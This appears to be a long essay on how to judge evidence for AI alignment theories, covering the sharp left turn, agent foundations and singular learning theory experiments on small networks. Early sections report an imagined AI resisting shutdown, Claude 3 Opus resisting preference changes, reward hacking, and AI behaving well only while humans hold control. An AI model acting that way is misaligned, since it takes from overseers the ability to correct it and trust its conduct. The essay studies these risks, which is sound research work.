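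He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AIs to follow English instructions in video games, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. It all works, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn and starts resisting shutdown. The earlier tests did not reveal the danger because a system headed for this failure would pass them about as often as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1.

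*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* makes a related point with its "King Lear" problem. Lear judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away. Similarly, developers can only observe how an AI behaves while humans are in control.

Soares answered the objection that his view is unfalsifiable by naming in advance some results that he would not count against it, such as a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, because most of the early evidence he expected was already available. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* still trace the difficulty of aligning superintelligence to basic features of the problem. The objection also persists,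 and *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a response in which an AI company, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, accuses the book of relying on vague theoretical arguments and parables.

Today's evidence can still be useful when a theory has a threshold, but its value depends on how likely it is that today's systems have crossed that threshold. Suppose a funder thinks such a theory is 50% likely to be true. A test finds dangerous behaviour with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and the system is above the threshold, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

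| Chance that the system is above the threshold | Confidence in the theory if the test finds danger | Confidence if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% | 83% | 36% |

A figure like 5% might have suited the language models of 2022, which mostly answered questions, but it is much harder to defend for the systems of 2026, which carry out long tasks on their own. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential growth in capabilities and a possible recent acceleration as developers start to use AI to build AI. As systems become more like the ones a theory describes, their behaviour should count more for or against it.

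A believer in the theory can respond to a test that finds no danger by concluding that the threshold must be higher. Bayes' rule partly supports this. In the second row of the table, if the theory is true, such a result lowers the chance that the system was above the threshold from 50% to 10%. But it also lowers the theory's own probability, to 36%, and the same result from a stronger system would lower it again. Soares never says where the threshold is. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he only hoped to recognise those thresholds when he saw them.

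The evidence so far fits both readings. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that the classic theory of misalignment predicts a lot of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and that this has not happened. It acknowledges the objection that the models may still be too weak to take over and so have no reason to try. Soares predicted in 2022 that scores on alignment tests would improve before the sharp left turn and create a false sense of security, so better scores are weak evidence against him.

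Present-day networks are stronger evidence against more specific claims. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher at Anthropic revisits several threat models after two years. One was that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, might by itself produce a coherent misaligned model. The researcher already thought this unlikely and now thinks it even less likely. Another was that reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks would select for misaligned agents, which the researcher had given a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Someone who divides a theory this way can accept evidence from today's models against one part and still hold the rest.

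Theorists also have to treat favourable and unfavourable results alike. In 2024, researchers found that the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted attempts to change its preferences, as some theorists had long expected AI systems to do. If they count this in their favour, they can't dismiss well-behaved models as too weak to be informative. If such resistance had probability 0.6 when their theory was true and 0.2 when it was false, finding it would raise a 20% confidence in the theory to 43%, and not finding it would lower that confidence to 11%. A funder who hears only about the successes will therefore end up too confident.

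Soares may also be wrong about what the threshold depends on. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It reconciles the two positions partly by considering how much an AI works on its own and how much humans supervise it, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Researchers could test the role of supervision in today's systems by holding a model's capabilities fixed, reducing supervision in steps, and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse.

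### Theories that make no claim about trained networks

Some conceptual work doesn't predict anything about neural networks, now or later. One example is agent foundations, the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is and what kinds of agents are possible. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he spends his working life reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. He compares asking for one to asking why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair thinks current models don't display what the field is trying to understand. The laws that govern AI systems are already known, since people wrote the learning algorithms, but researchers don't understand what follows from them. Altair's model for this kind of work is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

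Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, tries to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she says it should produce a rigorous definition of an aligned agent and algorithms that researchers can prove are safe. Failing a proof, she would accept a conjecture with very strong support, like those used in cryptography. She also argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate a trend without a theory that explains it, because behaviour may shift to a different regime that earlier measurements gave no sign of.

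Her master's thesis shows what progress looks like in this programme. It concerns infra-Bayesianism, her theory of how to act in a world too complicated to describe exactly. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen after each decision, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a whole set of them. The agent values a decision by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose it makes N decisions in a row, with values v₁ to v_N, and the best available decision has value v*. Its regret is the total it loses by having to learn which decision is best:

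R(N) = N · v* − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

If somebody proves that the regret over N decisions is never more than C√N, for some constant C, the average regret per decision is at most C/√N. Making a hundred times as many decisions reduces this limit by a factor of ten. Kosoy thinks her thesis is valuable mainly because it helps us understand such bounds and makes her more confident that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach. No experiment on a language model could refute the theorem, because the language model doesn't run the algorithm that the theorem describes.

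Impossibility results can also be established without training a network. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfect agent that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can determine which, so no algorithm can implement AIXI.

But a funder wants to know whether a theorem's assumptions hold for the systems that developers will build, and a proof can't settle that. Kosoy's interview contains an example. Mathematicians have proved that learning from arbitrary data can be intractable, even when a neural network could represent the right answer exactly. Yet neural networks learn many real tasks. The theorems are correct, but the real world must have some helpful structure that the theorems leave out, and researchers learned this by training networks. Kosoy accepts that her theory needs facts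 about the world as well as mathematics, though she thinks physics and the other sciences may already supply enough of those facts.

A long comment under Altair's essay argues that if a theory of agents has no implications for humans or current AI models, there is little reason to expect it to hold for the first dangerous AI. Humans and current models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and researchers can run cheap experiments on the models. Another commenter replies that thought experiments and mathematics gave science relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The first commenter answers that such ideas succeeded only after scientists had tested and refined them. Both have a point, since good ideas can come from thought alone, but other people generally need some further reason to trust them.

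A funder of this work has little to check. In her Manifund application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for her group, CORAL. The goals were to find and train someone and to produce new papers. She listed the research direction proving "largely unsuccessful" as a possible failure, but did not explain how a donor would recognise that. The application raised nothing. But CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, funded by five other sources, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some funders do pay for theory without predictions.

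Theorists could list the assumptions that a theorem makes about the world or about learning algorithms, and say which of them researchers can measure now. That could give funders more information for judging the work, and theorists would not have to claim that the theorem is about language models. Kosoy herself wants theory and experiment to inform each other, praises singular learning theory for its closer contact with experiments, and plans to set up an experimental group.

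### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he lost them in the park. He thinks the way people fund research encourages researchers to work on what is easiest.

He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides so that a human can judge between them. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even if nobody believes his question matters more than Alice's.

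The effect compounds quickly. Suppose 100 researchers split evenly between hard and easy questions, and funders renew only the grants that produced results in the past year. Each year, 10% of the researchers on hard questions produce results, against 80% of those on easy ones. After two years, on average, 32 researchers are still working on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones.

A funder who insists on early confirmed predictions adds to this pressure, because small networks are cheap to train and produce results quickly. The pressure may partly explain the complaint by Murfet's sceptic that researchers had tried SLT on questions that ordinary tests could already answer. Researchers need such questions to check a new method, but a funder who keeps rewarding work on them gives researchers no reason to move on to questions that ordinary tests can't answer.

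Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model doesn't show that the easy questions are the wrong ones. A later review of his essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. If a hard question has a 1% chance of being answered and an easier one has a 40% chance, but the easier answer is worth a twentieth as much, the easier question is worth twice as much in expectation. This result depends on the assumed value of the easier answer, however, and Wentworth thinks most of the easier work contributes nothing to the problems that matter.

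The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt offers a way to resist this pressure while still using evidence from current systems. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), he argues that trends in current machine learning are a good starting point for forecasts but miss abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. Thought experiments can catch some of these. He asks, for example, what would happen if an AI did most of its learning while in use rather than in training. Its behaviour might then depend more on its own drives and less on what its developers had trained into it, and the change could come suddenly. But he thinks thought experiments are unreliable on details. Early ones assumed a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a wide range of abilities.

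Steinhardt's *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022) gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2. He would accept twice as much weight on thought experiments as on current systems, but he considers a ratio of 5 to 1 in either direction indefensible. Suppose current models suggest a 5% chance of some failure and a thought experiment suggests 60%. A weighted average of the two is 23% with Steinhardt's own ratio and 42% with the reverse, while the ratios he rejects give 14% and 51%. One commenter objected that the right weights depend on the question, and Steinhardt agreed that specific disagreements are more useful to discuss. His weights are still a reason for funders to reserve some money for questions that nobody can test yet, while expecting the rest of the work to produce predictions.

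Soares would accept two kinds of evidence against his view: a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AI passing important capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. Altair and Kosoy look for definitions that capture what an agent is, and for theorems or well-supported conjectures about which agents are safe. Wentworth wants to see researchers make progress on the hard problems themselves.

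## Singular learning theory: deriving stagewise learning and testing it

Researchers who apply singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment want it to describe networks like today's, so unlike Altair and Kosoy, they can't develop their theory without training networks. Since 2023 they have published a series of experiments testing it. Murfet and his sceptic agreed that some of SLT's predictions had come true. The value of those results depends on how much of each prediction came from Watanabe's mathematics and how much came from assumptions the experimenters had to add to apply it to a trained network.

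### The free energy formula

Neural networks are singular because many settings of their parameters produce the same behaviour. In many networks, for instance, one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any output. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet treats such symmetries as the boring part, since they come with the network's design. He is more interested in why some solutions have more freedom than others.

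Suppose that near one solution the loss (the network's error on its data) is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten parameters, so changing any parameter increases the loss. Near another solution it is a sum of only eight squares, so two of the parameters can change without affecting the loss. In cases like these, the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, is half the number of squares, so it is 5 for the first solution and 4 for the second.

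In general, λ is defined by how quickly the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε gets smaller. This volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so halving ε divides it by 32 for the first solution but only by 16 for the second. A solution with a lower λ keeps more of this volume as ε shrinks, and is considered simpler in SLT.

A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over all of them, and shifts that probability towards the settings that fit the data as more examples arrive. The result is the posterior. Watanabe proved that, for a large number of examples n, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

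F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss and the logarithm is natural. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), so nearly all of it ends up in the region with the lowest F. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy counts for more as data accumulate.

For example, a simple solution A might have a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, while a more complex solution B has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 10.

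| Examples (n) | F of A | F of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.4 | 87.1 | 54 billion to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 119.1 | 190 to 1 for A |
| 1,250 | 139.3 | 133.8 | 230 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 176.0 | 10¹⁷ to 1 for B |

The two are equal where n / log n = (10 − 2) / (0.10 − 0.05) = 160, which happens near n = 1,120. Increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 1,250 turns strong odds for A into strong odds for B. In SLT, such a jump is a phase transition. In simpler statistical models, the posterior instead settles gradually around one best setting.

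If a network has several solutions of this kind, the posterior should move through them from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate, with the loss falling and λ rising in steps. This is SLT's main prediction about learning, and the theory implies it for a Bayesian learner with enough data.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover training

Developers train neural networks with SGD, which follows a single path through parameter space and never computes a posterior. In a review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the July 2023 agenda for applying SLT to alignment, Kosoy wrote that SLT lacked an account of how SGD relates to ideal Bayesian inference. Because exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, she suggested extending the theory to SGD itself, or to some practical sampling method that approaches the posterior in the limit. She wrote that SLT also lacked an account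 of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. With both accounts, she thought, SLT would straightforwardly become the theory for understanding deep learning.

The agenda had conjectured that most of the sudden changes researchers had reported during training, and had called phase transitions, were phase transitions in SLT's sense. It argued that the two have a common cause, because the shape of the loss surface determines where the posterior concentrates and also steers SGD. But the agenda conceded that physicists have no meaningful notion of a phase transition in an individual particle, which is roughly what one training run corresponds to. Murfet told AXRP that the step from the posterior to SGD was not theoretically justified in any rigorous sense. One could still assume that the two learning processes are similar, make a prediction, and test it.

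*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, argues that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue have derived SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to prefer singular solutions, but growing empirical evidence that they do. So the case for linking SGD to Bayesian learning still rests mostly on experiments.

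An experimenter needs further assumptions as well. The full formula is

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

where m is another geometric quantity and the remainder includes the effect of the prior. With unlimited data the last two terms don't matter. With a few hundred or a few thousand examples they can delay a transition or remove it, and researchers understand them much less well than the LLC. The experimenter must also decide what plays the part of n during training. A natural choice is the number of examples the network has seen so far, but nothing in the theorem says so.

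### Measuring complexity

For most networks nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained parameters and take many small, noisy gradient steps, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards where they began. Then they compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the start)

Here β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noisy steps, and one choice is 1 / log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of about 72. If the network has many settings that are almost as good, the noisy steps find them, so the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low.

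Murfet had been extremely pessimistic that anyone could estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) in large models. Estimation turned out to work well for deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear units) with up to 100 million parameters, where researchers could check the estimates against known true values. He said in 2024 that they had basically no idea whether the estimates for language models were accurate. He trusted changes in the LLC more than its absolute value. Nearly every test of SLT on trained networks relies on the auxiliary assumption that LLC estimates are reliable enough for the test.

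### A toy network with a calculated answer

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the six from them. Each number corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and the important solutions arrange these arrows in regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the numbers and omits the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

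The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The difference of 1.5 in λ has a simple explanation: the hexagon fixes the sixth arrow, which takes two parameters, and one further parameter that goes with it. That is three fewer free parameters, and each counts for a half. The group also estimated the difference in the constant terms, which it took to come mainly from the prior, at about 2.75. The two free energies are then equal where

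0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. When the group drew random samples from the actual posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, the switch from pentagon to hexagon came between 600 and 700.

This is a risky prediction in Meehl's sense because it is a specific number and none of the quantities in the equation came from the experiment. It does depend on the constant term, without which the predicted switch moves to about 445, and the experiment would have contradicted that. The result shows that a theorem about very large n can work at n = 600 in a tiny network. Because the learner was Bayesian, the result is not yet evidence about SGD.

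When the group trained the same network by SGD, it never saw the step from pentagon to hexagon, the only transition for which theory and experiment had both given a number. Other transitions between polygons did occur, and in these the loss fell while the estimated LLC rose, as in the main prediction. To see them more easily, the group started training close to a four-sided solution with a high loss, but even then fewer than ten of 30 random starts produced a transition. In a second experiment, it started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, and again the loss levelled off at the values of the known polygons. The training set stayed at 1,000 examples throughout and the network went over it repeatedly, so the amount of data was not growing in the theorem's sense.

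Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior has a phase transition between the same two solutions. The posterior can also have a transition that SGD doesn't make, because SGD may have no easy path between the solutions, so the missing hexagon doesn't refute the hypothesis. For most of the transitions they saw, the free energies crossed as the hypothesis requires, but for two the calculation was inconclusive. The conjecture is reasonable, but it means that a transition's failure to appear doesn't count against the theory. Only transitions that do appear can refute the conjecture, mainly those where the loss and the LLC fall together.

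### Stages in two small transformers

Early in 2024, an overlapping group studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two of them. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context, which meant predicting the next output after seeing several inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule.

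The group estimated the LLC at many points in training and drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five developmental stages for each network. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched these stages. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached, but the estimates were stable enough to use.

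| Stage | Training steps | What the network learned or changed | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next word-piece from the current one | Rises |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four | Rises |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous word-piece strengthens | Falls |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Completes a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text | Rises |
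| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples | Rises |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | Rises |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero | Falls |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers | Falls |

The group found no significant change in the fifth stage of each network's training. Training divided into similar stages when the group repeated it with other random starts.

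The group describes the connection between SLT and these stages as an analogy. In the theory, the posterior stays at one solution and then jumps to another, so it seemed reasonable to treat a plateau in the LLC curve as a pause between changes. Nobody derived the number of stages, their length or their content from SLT.

Eight matches out of ten is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because something changes in a network during any period of several thousand steps, and the group chose its measurements for each setting. The group had less choice over a few of them, since other researchers had already described the pattern-continuing circuit in language models of exactly this design and how to measure it. The LLC curve marked out the period in which that circuit formed without using that knowledge. This is a real success for the LLC as an instrument for detecting changes, but it doesn't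 show that they happen for the reason the free energy formula gives. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish a causal connection.

### Steady loss and falling complexity

The LLC falls in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages. Murfet presented these stages as fulfilling his mid-2023 prediction of steady loss and a falling LLC. He said the prediction followed from the free energy formula by elementary steps.

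Part of it does. Take solution B again, with a loss of 0.05 and λ = 10, and a new solution C, with the same loss and λ = 6. The loss terms cancel, and

F of B − F of C = (10 − 6) log n

This is 24.9 at n = 500 and 30.4 at n = 2,000. C has the lower free energy for any n above 1. Two papers from 2026 use the same rule. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet use λ to identify which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* applies the rule to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a general rule.

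But the rule doesn't explain why a learner would move from B to C. If C is better than B from the start, a Bayesian learner is already at C. To predict a fall in the LLC during training, one has to assume that something holds the network at the more complex solution for a while.

The neglected terms of the formula could explain a transition from B to C. Suppose the constant term for C is 28 higher than for B, because the prior gives less probability to the parameters around C. Then B has the lower free energy until 4 log n = 28, or n ≈ 1,100, and C has it from then on. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) mentions this explanation for transitions that reduce complexity. Alternatively, SGD may find B first, because B is easier to reach, and then drift slowly towards C while the loss stays level. The collapsing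 weights in the regression transformer would fit this second explanation, since parameters that the network no longer uses can change freely. However, this explanation depends on the behaviour of SGD, which the theorem does not cover.

The loss wasn't quite level in practice either. The network kept improving on typical sequences during the third and fourth regression stages. If the later solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the two main terms favour it at every n, so the difficulty is the same. Murfet and his co-authors put forward the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis in the same year as his prediction. A joint fall in loss and LLC also fits that hypothesis poorly, because it is the kind of transition least likely to have a Bayesian counterpart. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

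So the free energy formula gave the direction a change would take if one occurred, but the expectation that one would occur came from an unstated assumption. The falling LLC is still some evidence for singular learning theory, because a well-known theory of stagewise learning in deep linear networks describes only increases in complexity. But grokking, which had been in the literature since 2022, is a move to a simpler solution that fits the training data equally well, so anyone who knew about it had some reason to expect other such moves.

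### Looking inside single components

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same small language model more closely. They estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time, keeping all the other weights fixed. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier parts of the text to use. They could also replace the general training text with a particular kind, such as computer code, to see how much a head contributed on that kind of text.

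The paper makes two predictions about code. Heads that mostly store common phrases should have a lower LLC on code than on general text, if those phrases are rare in code. Heads that continue repeated patterns should have a higher LLC on code, because programmers constantly repeat variable names and syntax. Both predictions held. Two pattern-continuing heads also had nearly identical LLCs on general text but different ones on code. The researchers inferred that one of them had specialised, then disabled each head in turn to see which of the model's predictions got worse. The examples most affected by disabling the supposedly specialised head did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

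These predictions could have failed, and the last one led to a check by an independent method. But they follow from reading the LLC as a measure of how much information a component holds about some data. They depend little on the free energy formula, and would still hold if SGD turned out to be nothing like Bayesian learning. The group did not predict the more striking result, that heads with the same job have LLC curves of the same shape across training, and says it was not obvious in advance how the LLC would relate to what the heads do.

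Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers begin to cooperate at around the third language stage. They tested this with refined LLCs and found evidence of a circuit for longer phrases that nobody had described before. They have some confidence in which of two heads has the higher LLC, but don't vouch for the values themselves.

### A general method that gives way to memory

Carroll and colleagues came closest to deriving a result about transformers from the formula. They trained a network with 2.65 million parameters on in-context regression with a fixed set of M hidden rules. The network can do well either by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any linear rule, or by memorising the M rules and working out which one applies. Memorising is always more accurate on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, and it should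 need a more complex network.

The formula then gives three cases. When M is small, memorising is simpler and more accurate, so the network should go straight to it. When M is moderate, memorising is more accurate but more complex, so the network should first approach ridge regression and then move away from it. When M is large, memorising improves accuracy so little that ridge regression should last until the end of training. In the earlier example, halving the difference in loss between A and B and doubling the difference in λ moves the switch from about 1,120 examples to about 5,500.

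The networks did all three. Those trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorising, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 finished in between. In networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules fell and then rose during training, which is the sign of a network moving towards the general method before it turns to the special one.

Most of this evidence is accommodation, because earlier researchers had published both the threshold and the temporary use of ridge regression before the theory explained them. The new measurement was complexity, estimated by the LLC. The explanation requires the LLC of the memorising networks to rise with M, and to pass that of ridge regression at about the value of M where that temporary use first appears. The estimates did both, and could easily not have, so that one curve provides most of the paper's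 support for the theory.

Two results did not fit the theory. The estimated LLC stopped rising above 32 rules, although memorising each extra rule should raise it. The group suggests that the networks had perhaps not memorised completely. The second mismatch is more serious. However small the gain from memorising, n eventually outgrows log n, so the formula implies that networks always abandon ridge regression eventually. Above the threshold, they never did. They may have lacked capacity or training time, they may have lost some of their ability to change, or SGD and Bayesian learning may differ on this point. The group investigated but reached no firm conclusion. As things stand, a network that abandons ridge regression counts in the theory's favour, and a defender can always blame a short training run when one doesn't.

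### A mouse that learns in stages

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They first proved a version of the free energy formula that replaces loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. The proof covers worlds like theirs, in which chance plays no part in what an action does. They then predicted that under SGD, regret should fall in sudden drops between level periods, and that the LLC should rise at each drop. The first prediction carries little risk, because other researchers had already seen stagewise learning in such agents, but the second is much more specific.

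The agent is a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid, looking for cheese that is often in the top-left corner and otherwise anywhere. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the group could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC for 25 independently trained networks.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
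| 2 | Heads for the top-left, taking the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The networks stayed in each phase for a long time and moved between phases fairly quickly, and the LLC rose rapidly at each move. The group had picked the settings for these 25 runs because they produced two transitions most often, so the runs are weak evidence of how common stages are. But the group did not select for a rising LLC, so the second prediction had a fair chance of failing.

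The formula also implies that a transition should come later when there is less to gain from it. The group varied how much the agent discounts delayed rewards. When delay matters less, the mouse incurs less regret by wandering up and left, and the networks did take longer to leave phase 1. At some settings they skipped phase 2, which is consistent with the formula if the middle solution never has the lowest free energy. Most other accounts would also predict that a weaker incentive slows learning.

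In phase 3 the LLC drifted downwards in every run, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. This is the clearest example so far of the pattern that Murfet predicted, although it was not one of the paper's own two predictions. Elliott and colleagues attribute the drift to SGD settling into simpler representations of the same policy. If they are right, the missing assumption is the one about SGD, that training reaches a complicated representation first and simplifies it afterwards. They too leave the exact relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem, so the first gap that Kosoy identified remains.

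### The four axes of failure

The 2023 agenda listed four "axes of failure", the simplest ways its authors thought the programme could be wrong, and set aside six months for the first checks. One was that transitions might be too infrequent, with most of a network's structure forming gradually. In the small transformers, the main abilities that researchers knew to look for did form within the stages. But the worry remains, because Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network, and this method could therefore miss whatever forms gradually or on a small scale.

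Transitions might instead be too frequent to tell the important ones from the trivial ones. Murfet expects something like this in large models, where one part of the network forms a circuit while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents, and the overall loss never levels off. His answer was to measure components separately, which worked for the heads of a two-layer language model. The same measurements help with the third worry, that transitions might be too large and involve most of the network at once, because they showed different heads following clearly different courses. The agenda had already given a reason to doubt that transitions would be so large, which is that networks can learn well even when researchers restrict learning to a small number of directions in parameter space.

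The last possibility was that researchers would understand each transition in isolation but be unable to combine these findings into a quantitative understanding of the finished network. They have made the least progress on this problem. The known circuits connect heads in different layers, but the agenda's eventual goal was to read a network's whole program from the history of its transitions, and these experiments are a long way from that.

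Larger models pose a separate difficulty. Murfet reported in 2024 that a model with 160 million parameters seemed to go through similar stages to the one with 3 million. Researchers have since applied LLC methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a reward model, which scores another model's answers, with 9 billion. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that this work lacked an independently identified mechanism to compare the LLC with and a standard for how far the noisy steps may move the parameters. Nor had anyone separated the LLC from the Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters. The deep linear networks in which researchers checked LLC estimates against known values had at most 100 million parameters.

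### From phase transitions to developmental stages

In July 2023 the agenda was about phase transitions. By February 2024 Timaeus had started to speak of developmental stages, a term borrowed from biology, because the changes it had found in the two transformers were not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps, which it thought were the wrong timescale. It also said it didn't predict that all structure forms in such stages.

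The agenda had already said much the same about phase transitions, so that second remark was not a retreat. The researchers did retreat on speed. Phase transitions in SLT are most recognisable by their suddenness, and in the worked example a transition needs only a quarter more data to complete. The fourth regression stage lasted from step 126,000 to step 320,000, longer than all the earlier stages together. If the researchers had still required transitions to be sudden, they would have had to count this stage as evidence against the conjecture.

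A transition might look slow in a real network because how sudden a change looks depends on what one measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a network's overall loss can change sharply without an abrupt change in any single component, so an analysis of the components can correctly find only gradual change. This means that slow stages need not count against SLT, but also that a sudden drop in the loss was never strong evidence of a phase transition in SLT's sense.

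The new term, "stage", and the prediction about steady loss made the theory harder to refute, because a stage can be short or long and the LLC can rise or fall during it. The main terms of the formula still rule out a network that moves to a more complex solution without becoming more accurate, and experimenters could look for that. The gridworld paper ruled out more by specifying which way the LLC had to move when regret dropped sharply. Its transitions were also fairly quick again, in a problem simple enough for one solution to follow another cleanly. This restores some of the testability lost by switching to "stage", though so far only in that gridworld.

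## Whether other accounts explain the same results as singular learning theory

Years before anyone applied singular learning theory (SLT) to transformers, theorists could explain why simple networks learn in stages. Physicists also have other ways to calculate a network's free energy. If one of these accounts predicts the same observations, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the experiments barely favour SLT over it.

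### Thermodynamics without singularities

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts modeling learning as Bayesian and agrees that Watanabe's formula holds for any fixed network given enough data. He objects to how people interpret the experiments. Free energy and heat capacity, the quantity behind estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), are thermodynamic concepts, and both exist for any Bayesian learner. SLT's distinctive claim is that their values come from singularities, solutions around which the loss is flatter than a quadratic bowl. Vaintrob thinks the experiments don't depend on this claim.

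A small change to the loss can remove a singularity. If the loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂⁴, the squared term contributes ½ to the LLC, λ, and the fourth power contributes ¼, so λ = ¾. Adding 0.001w₂² raises λ to 1 in the limit of unlimited data, the same as for any ordinary quadratic minimum in two dimensions. But the added term matters only once the data confine w₂ to a very narrow range, which takes around a million examples. An estimate from 10,000 examples will be roughly ¾, which correctly describes the network at that scale but differs from the theorem's value of 1.

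Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, seems to have encountered this effect with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, and no two different polynomials agree across a whole interval, so the model isn't singular and λ should be half that number, 25.5. The estimates for polynomials were lower than the theory implies, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower range. Lakkapragada suggests that the narrow range creates singularities. A more likely reason is that x⁵⁰ is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss.

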